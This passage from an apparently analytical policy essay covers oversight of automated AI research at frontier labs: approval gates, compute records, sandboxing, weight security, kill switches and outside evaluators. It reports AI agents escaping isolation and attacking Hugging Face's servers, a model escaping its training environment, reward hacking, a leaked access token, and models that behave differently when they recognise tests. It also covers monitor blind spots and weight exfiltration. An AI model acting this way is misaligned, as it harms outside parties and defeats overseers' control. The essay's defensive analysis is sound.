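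On paper, this does well on the four conditions. The dissent helps with understanding and independence, and the head of safety gets the power to refuse that the Safety Advisory Group lacked. But everyone with a veto is a senior employee of the company. Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and to ordinary technical staff. He thinks completing the full list would be a big improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's stage reviews, which it described in November, partly fill that gap.

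### When the model recognises the test

Much of the evidence in any AI safety case comes from tests, and a test provides weaker evidence about a model that can recognise it. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and they have a test that catches 90% of deceptive models and never fails an honest one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. Now suppose that a deceptive model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does. The chance then falls only to about 6% after a pass. If a deceptive model always recognises the test, the chance stays at 10%, however many times the reviewers repeat the test.

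Current models are somewhere in between. Lermen cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to tell test transcripts from real use. It scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recognising a test also seems to affect behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal signal for recognising a test, the model misbehaved modestly more often. But another study that Lermen cites found that reasoning models gave more unsafe answers when they seemed to think they were being tested, and Google DeepMind researchers concluded in 2025 that models did not yet show worrying levels of stealth.

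OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track how often models recognise tests and block any run in which the rate exceeds a set limit. That is sensible, but the limit has to apply to the right measurement. A 5% limit on written mentions of being tested would have let Mythos through, even though probes of its internals found signs that it recognised the test in far more transcripts.

### Rubber stamps and races

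Many people expect approval gates to weaken over time. Lermen cites research on older kinds of automation showing that people stop double-checking once the first few results turn out fine, and he thinks the problem will be worse in AI research because it is harder to spot-check. If reviewers approve every request for a year, the requests might all have been good, or the reviewers might have stopped reading them.

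Airports have a partial remedy for a similar problem. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the scan of a real bag, and supervisors can see how many the screeners catch. A developer could likewise add a deliberately flawed training plan to the approval queue every few weeks. Fewer gates would also help, since someone who rules on ten requests a year will probably read them more carefully than someone who rules on ten an hour.

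OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can reject its own model. That decision was fairly easy, though. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, presented it as a normal product decision, made because users wouldn't have liked the model. It would be much harder to reject a model that customers would love but that might be unsafe.

Competition is the more serious problem. Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that companies "can and will" remove the human from the loop once the human no longer contributes to it. The delay from approvals also becomes proportionally larger as research speeds up. If a new model takes 26 weeks, three one-week approvals add about 12% to that time. If AI cuts the 26 weeks to six, the same approvals add 50%. Companies can recover some of this time by starting each review while the previous stage is still running, but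 people can't read faster to keep up with faster agents.

A company under pressure would therefore be tempted to drop its gates just when they matter most. That pressure has already drawn public criticism. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the "breakneck pursuit" of AI that can build itself. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety requirements slow its releases and said it was accepting the delay.

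A company can more easily continue to bear that burden if its competitors bear it too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't yet said where the threshold would be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

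## Control of computing power, security and shutdown

Like any approval rule, the shared checks that OpenAI proposes depend on a developer's ability to enforce its own decisions. A manager can block a training run only if agents can't find chips elsewhere, can't leave the company's computers, and stop when staff tell them to. The technical minimum therefore has four parts.

| Part | Input | Action | Output | How it fails |
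| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute record | Each job's owner, purpose and chip use, and logs of what its agents do | Compare actual use with approved use | An alert when the two differ | A job runs unregistered, or an approved job does something else |
| Isolation | Each attempt by an agent to reach another system | Allow listed connections and block the rest | Agents that affect only their own environment | A software flaw or wrong setting leaves a way out |
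| Weight protection | Each request to read or move model weights | Check who is asking and limit how much data can leave | Weights that stay on the developer's machines | A thief, an insider or an agent gets valid credentials |
| Stop | An order from a person or a monitor | Cut off the job, withdraw access or return to an earlier version | No further actions by that job or model | Nobody gives the order, or the mechanism breaks |

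Clymer and colleagues treat shutdown as part of an incident response plan, in which staff who detect suspicious activity restrict the agents' access and, if necessary, shut them down.

### What the chips are doing

Part of the record tracks how chip time is used. A company with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If registered jobs and idle time add up to only 238,000, something else has used the other 2,000, the equivalent of about 83 chips running all day. Over a 30-day month that comes to 60,000 chip-hours, and somebody should find out what used them.

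Bookkeeping can reveal an unregistered job, but not an approved job that is doing the wrong thing. An agent given chips for an experiment could use them to look for security holes, and the totals would still match. The record therefore has to include what agents do. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring hierarchy much like the one Google DeepMind's researchers proposed. Its first layer checks a model's internal activity at every token, and later layers examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects that models' written reasoning may become less useful to monitors, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

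In November, OpenAI announced a central register called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job must get an ID from it, and any job that runs agents must have an approved safety case. The check happens when a job requests output from a model. A training run on existing text doesn't need model output, so the company would probably still need the chip-hour count to find an unapproved run.

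Anthropic aims to have its "eyes on everything" records in place by 1 January 2027. It still listed them as a goal in October 2026, so they were presumably incomplete then.

### Keeping agents inside

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment for running code that might be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run cyberattack tests in a sandbox without internet access by default. The sandbox should connect only to the model itself, and testers should check this before every test. Anthropic disclosed these rules after three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because someone had mistakenly left a testing partner's environment connected to the internet. The company concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

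One layer of containment is too few for a test that runs thousands of times. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping in a single run, the chance of at least one escape in 1,200 independent runs is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. A second layer that fails just as rarely, and for unrelated reasons, reduces this to about 0.1%. But real layers often share software and passwords, so they can fail together, and agents that communicate can tell each other about a way out.

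Tests also need stronger isolation than products do, because testers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems during one such test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

Some tests need internet access, so isolation can't be total. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access for a test in which the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. For such tests, Anthropic wants to establish with the testers whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its task.

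### Who could steal the weights

The usual standard for the security of model weights is a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources behind one attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
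| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The weight security that Clymer and colleagues want in place by Threshold Two corresponds to at least level 4 and probably level 5.

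Frontier developers seem to be well short of this. Anthropic's roadmap doesn't use RAND's numbers, but the company hopes its current models are "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, which sounds like level 3. It says it can't promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. But Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams by early 2027, and in November 2026 it announced it had met its own threshold for accelerated research. If it keeps to those dates, most of the security improvements will come after the capability they are supposed to precede.

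The strongest protection would be to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. In May, Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, though without equally strong physical protection. It also planned to move some systems for running models into isolated environments soon.

OpenAI's position in July was probably worse. Its agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI's summary of the incident mentions no stolen weights, and the weights may have had separate protection. But level 3 is supposed to withstand insiders, and that part of the network failed to stop agents already inside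 it.

A model that copies its own weights out is another kind of insider. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at many of the individual skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers, at least in simplified tests. Because the weights are large, limiting outgoing traffic can slow such a transfer. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can send out one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. A cap of 10 megabits a second extends that to about nine days, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic for this reason.

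### Stopping and going back

Control Room can also stop a job. The job sends its ID with every request for model output, and the software running the model checks that the job is still authorised. After a stop order, the check fails and the job gets no more output. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the job stopping. If Control Room goes down, the software refuses every request. OpenAI put this critical check in the software running the model, not in each job's code, because researchers constantly change that code.

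CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of the job may continue without the model. Programs that an agent has already started, or software it has installed on another company's servers, could therefore keep running. No switch at OpenAI can stop someone from running a stolen copy of the weights. The Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentions growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Any switch such a bill required would have the same limits unless isolation and weight protection also worked.

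When the problem is in the model rather than the job, staff can withdraw access to the model, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the July attack. They can also go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. It discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and continued from an earlier checkpoint.

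Returning to an earlier checkpoint works only if staff notice the problem while they still have a clean one. It can also mean restarting training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that after a research model got out of its training environment in September, OpenAI decided not to resume that model's training and planned a new run.

### The attack on Hugging Face

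In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Axios, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

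The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents' activity on 19 July, and they connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed, but the people leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

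Of the four parts, only a record of what the agents were doing was missing. Isolation existed but failed, and staff could have stopped the tests. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had studied this attack for weeks, and its monitors might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

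Extra alerts alone wouldn't have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. Anthropic's reviewers made a similar mistake when they dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most serious alerts, it now sensibly requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

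The tests also encouraged agents to keep going. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken or impossible task and stop safely. Staff still need a way to stop models from outside, but they should have to use it less often.

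Anthropic was also slow to find its own incidents. The first happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI is still reviewing past activity, which has led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

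### Whether a developer can stop

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Path to Astra* (2026), by OpenAI, adds that the company's largest run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI introduced new safety and security requirements, and that some smaller experiments were still on hold. Work on customer products continued throughout.

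The September pause was broader, covering training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. It followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a gap in its restrictions to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

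These pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop its research for days or weeks when its leaders decide to. They do not show that it can stop an agent within minutes, which OpenAI failed to do on 20 September, or that a company would switch off a model that customers pay for. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI itself decided when to end them.

Anthropic organised its pause by type of work. It paused external cyberattack tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks and software in which a model trains) for several weeks. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading AI labs to reveal such a pause. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. This approach interrupts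 less work than pausing every run, but it depends on knowing which environments are dangerous. Before its July incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic's decision in April to freeze changes to its training environments for about a month is arguably better evidence of restraint, because no public incident forced it. The company imposed the freeze because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them. Training on existing environments could presumably continue, so this was not a full pause.

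OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and large-scale tests of their boundaries. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its new defences. The agents still found ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it then closed those routes. It found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that take more effort. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October.

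### What a 30-minute alert is worth

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If agents take *r* actions an hour, the number they complete before the stop is

*r* × (time to alert + time to decide + time to stop).

The July attack gives a rough value for *r*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events. On his personal website, Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report and gets 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July. That averages about 160 an hour, or 80 every half hour. A burst could be much faster, so the last column of the table assumes one action a second.

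| Response | Time until the stop | Actions at 160 an hour | Actions at one a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes to alert, 30 to decide | 1 hour | 160 | 3,600 |
| The 20 September run | About 2 hours 50 minutes | 450 | 10,000 |
| A monitor orders the stop immediately | 35 seconds | 2 | 35 |

By Dubach's account, 93 minutes passed in July between the agents' first recovered action and the first recovered command with full control of an outside machine, and the agents didn't enter Hugging Face's production systems until two days later. If monitors had flagged the first action, the new rule's one-hour limit would have stopped the agents before either event.

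However, a 30-minute alert gives almost no protection against a single quick act. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a maths task. Staff can cancel the token afterwards, but they can't take it back from anyone who has already copied it. An uncapped connection could also carry away a terabyte of weights before the alert arrived.

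The deciding question for each kind of action is whether it could do lasting harm before staff can stop it. If it could, the system has to block it in advance or hold it until a person approves. This applies at least to

- opening connections to the internet,
- reading or moving model weights,
- creating accounts or credentials,
- publishing code or data,
- changing the monitoring, the stop or the limits on compute.

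Agents can do most other things under monitoring alone, because staff can delete a bad file or repeat a failed experiment.

Anthropic has built some of these controls. Its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. In its internal tests, an AI classifier that detects an escape attempt blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The default traffic block is more dependable because a classifier can miss an attempt that looks harmless.

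In the long term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown for severe problems fully automatic, which would remove the half hour for a human decision. The failure on 20 September is a reason to test that shutdown regularly on live runs.

### Cost and delay

The usual objection to these controls is that they make research slower and more expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. If those models used 40% of a company's compute, monitoring would add 8% to its total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this when it calls the monitoring a "severe efficiency tax" that takes up a fifth of a computing cluster.

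Security work also takes money, staff and time. OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for investigating the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security push, according to Business Today. For a model that takes 26 weeks to develop, two pauses, one of two weeks and one of 11 days, would add about 14% to development time, even if all work on the model stopped.

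False alarms add to the expense. If a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and its monitors wrongly raise the highest alert on one in 1,000, staff have ten false emergencies a day. They would either lose a lot of work or start dismissing alerts, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. OpenAI also expects Astra's safeguards sometimes to interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, so the harm isn't only commercial.

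The burdens of the record, the stop and default blocking look bearable. OpenAI and Anthropic have already taken on many of them and are still releasing models. The objection is much stronger for weight security at levels 4 and 5. Isolated networks would slow researchers' work every day, and a smaller developer might not be able to afford them. Anthropic has run jobs in its prototype to measure the loss of productivity, but its roadmap gives no figure. If the loss is large, competition will put the same pressure on weight security as on approval gates.

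Customers and governments would also struggle to tell if a company cut corners on the cheaper parts. As CIOL notes, OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

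## Outside inspectors and the law

Governments and customers can find out whether a developer has cut corners only if someone outside the company can inspect its work. Lawmakers and government testers have centered most inspection arrangements on a model's public release, when people outside the company first get the chance to misuse it. Automated AI research happens earlier, inside the company, and sometimes uses models that are never released.

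### Before the public release

The acceleration METR found at Anthropic shows how wide this gap can be. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration is visible only if you count the company's unreleased models.

Suppose a company gives a new model to its researchers four months before customers get it, starts work on the successor the same day, and needs six months to finish. If the government tested the model in the week before release, the model would already have spent nearly four months writing training code, grading experiments and perhaps drafting changes to the alarms, and the successor would be almost two-thirds finished. The test might still protect customers, but it would come too late to address most worries about automated research.

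Governments could also be caught off guard. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject. Participants disagreed about how likely research was to become highly automated, but the workshop's report calls increasing automation a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

Unreleased models can now harm other companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models in another company's test. The European Union's AI Act still exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Leaving unreleased models alone was reasonable when a chatbot on a researcher's computer couldn't do much to anyone outside the building, and few people want officials supervising experiments.

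### From a first sign to an order to stop

An outside authority can stop something dangerous inside a developer only if the developer notices and reports it, an outsider checks the report, and somebody has the power to intervene.

Detecting an incident depends mostly on the company's own monitoring, which missed Anthropic's first incident for about three months. The law can help a little by protecting employees who speak up. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks. Frontier developers cannot punish them for warning the authorities about a catastrophic risk, and large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer from another team who notices something odd may not have the same protection.

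SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

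The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophe, as well as thefts of weights and losses of control that cause death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July attack injured nobody, so on a plain reading, OpenAI had to report it under SB 53 only if the agents' behaviour met the deception test. Lawyers could argue for months about whether it did. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Even if the law clearly applied, a 15-day period starting on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, would have ended on 4 August, more than three weeks after the break-in.

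A gradual speed-up isn't an incident under any of these rules, so no deadline begins if AI doubles the pace of a company's research and nothing goes wrong.

Outsiders can check more than they could a year ago. METR has worked inside Anthropic, and British and American government institutes test models by agreement with the companies. The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse.

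The process fails mostly at intervention. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. The law's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and for a company of that size, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, which is a serious threat to a product but doesn't end a training run in the United States.

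If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four work in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of cases. Making one step perfect raises this only to 51%. If nobody has the power to order a stop, the system will be stopped only if the company chooses to do so, however good the first three steps are.

### What the laws cover

The table compares the main laws, one bill and the White House accord. SB 813 appears as its sponsor proposed it in 2025.

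| Measure | Internal use? | Outside examiner required? | Loss of control or automated research? | Can anyone order a stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Yes: large developers must assess its catastrophic risks and send the state summaries | No: they must only describe how they use third parties | Loss of control yes, automated research no | No: fines only |
| California, SB 813 (2025 bill) | Only for models that a developer submits | No: certification is voluntary | Names model autonomy and escape | No: a private body could withdraw certification |
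| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | No | Largely as in California | No: fines only |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly: duties centre on models put on the market, though the code asks for risk assessment during development | Usually, under the code | Both, under the code | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
| White House accord | Promises internal controls | Promises one | Concerns superintelligence in general | No: it is voluntary |

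SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the public has to trust that the office, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, reads and understands them.

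The law defines catastrophic risk too narrowly for this subject. It covers a model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or evading control, if the result could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Faster research can make any of these happen sooner, but the definition doesn't cover speed itself. A company could therefore send California every summary on time without revealing that its pace of research had doubled.

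The EU's code lists the ability to automate AI research among the things developers should consider, and it makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It also requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, though the AI Act still applies to Meta.

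Under SB 813, the state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Because certifiers would have competed for customers, a developer could have shopped around for a lax one, though the attorney general could have cancelled that certifier's licence.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It applies to the major American developers at once, which no state law was designed to do, but ignoring it would not be illegal.

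The most informative official document on automated research so far is an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, which came from none of these. In it, the company said that it had met its own threshold. American securities law penalises misleading statements to investors in such documents, so a private company with no plans to sell shares would not have had this reason to make the announcement.

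### What OpenAI's framework covers

Developers have to turn these laws into company procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in the version available in May 2026, is both the company's published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its commitments under the EU code. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires.

The governance framework covers four risks: cyberattack, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It applies to models that OpenAI has released. It also applies "in some cases internally" to the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but it doesn't say which cases. This internal provision seems not to cover a model that helps design its successor while obeying every instruction.

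Loss of control has three tiers:

- In Tier 1, a model reliably completes multi-step tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations.
- In Tier 2, it is roughly equal to an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. For example, it could insert a hidden flaw that survives expert review.
- In Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control.

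A model reaches Tier 3 partly by being able to hide from monitors, so testers can't use a clean result from those monitors to show that a model is below that tier. Under the framework, a model counts as having crossed a threshold if the company can't rule it out, which partly solves this problem. OpenAI names self-improvement as one possible source of lost control, but none of the tiers specifies how much research a model must automate, or how fast.

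If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. It documents why it considers each model's risks acceptable, and decides at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. At the pace of releases in late 2026, that exception could apply quite often, although the new model would need its own report.

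The framework commits OpenAI to very little outside examination. Under it, the company "may" ask external experts, including independent evaluators, for input. OpenAI has since gone further by voluntarily bringing in outside groups such as Apollo Research.

### Examiners with a desk in the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside an AI developer with access to its unreleased models and data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to the idea on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

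METR had already run a less ambitious pilot covering one month. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is continuous. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

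Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is the only group at the top level. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more access than those at the lowest and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

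Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. CNA adds that Anthropic became more open during the talks. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose limits on access.

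Financial conflicts of interest are less of a problem here than in most auditing, at least for METR, which relies on donations, according to KSL. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. But Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a commercial consultancy, and consultancies generally have a financial interest in keeping their clients.

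Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access, and compares them to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because large banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

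He is right about the volume. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents produces a million tokens a day, six full-time readers would see about one token in 42,000. But the evaluators don't need to read everything. They could check whether the monitoring covers every kind of job, plant faults to see how many it catches, and ask staff which warnings managers ignored. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hopes it becomes standard.

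Bank inspectors also have legal authority. A bank that dislikes the findings can't end the inspections, and the regulator can order it to change. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order the company to do anything.

### What Anthropic took out

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of whether outside examination works when the company controls the evidence. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

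Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that an exact account of what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive. He said it would also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

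The roadmap argument is serious. If Anthropic had found, say, that a certain way of organising agents doubled the value of its experiments, publishing this in a safety report might speed up every competitor within weeks, which would defeat the report's purpose.

But the argument applies to almost any good evidence about acceleration, and the company decides when it applies. Evidence that there are no bottlenecks is useful to competitors, but a government would also need it to judge how much time it has. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted this analysis in particular. The company was also about to sell shares, so it had commercial reasons to be careful about what it published.

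METR also has broader reasons for wanting more evidence made public. Ajeya Cotra, who works there but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. The redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic researchers were both uncertain how to combine it, so it would help a great deal to have other researchers look at the same data and disagree.

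Still, because METR read the private version of Anthropic's August report, it could warn that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, KSL reports. In the pilot with four companies earlier in the year, METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. So heavy redaction isn't inevitable, though it may be worst for questions about what makes research faster, because competitors would value those answers most.

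The assessment began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, whereas the new terms let it redact only narrow categories of information. How much difference the new terms would have made depends on how Anthropic applies those categories, since it still gives computing and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly.

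A company could give the full evidence to a government institute under a duty of confidentiality. It could publish the details after a year, when competitors would probably have worked out most of them. Or a third party accepted by both sides could rule on disputed redactions. Each option has drawbacks, and a year is a long delay when the pace of AI development may be doubling, but any of them would be better than letting the company make the final decision on what to redact.

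### The August blueprint

In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The paper contains the full version of their 23 recommendations. It responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

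The document is cautious about the letter's claims. It finds some support for the claim that companies are nearing full automation, including a simple forecast by METR that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But it also reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. One danger it discusses is a growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else, which could give the company a large advantage in business or cyber operations.

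Because so much is uncertain, the researchers want policies that would be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They also want the policies to target serious and irreversible harms without slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

For the gap around internal deployment, the most relevant proposals are these:

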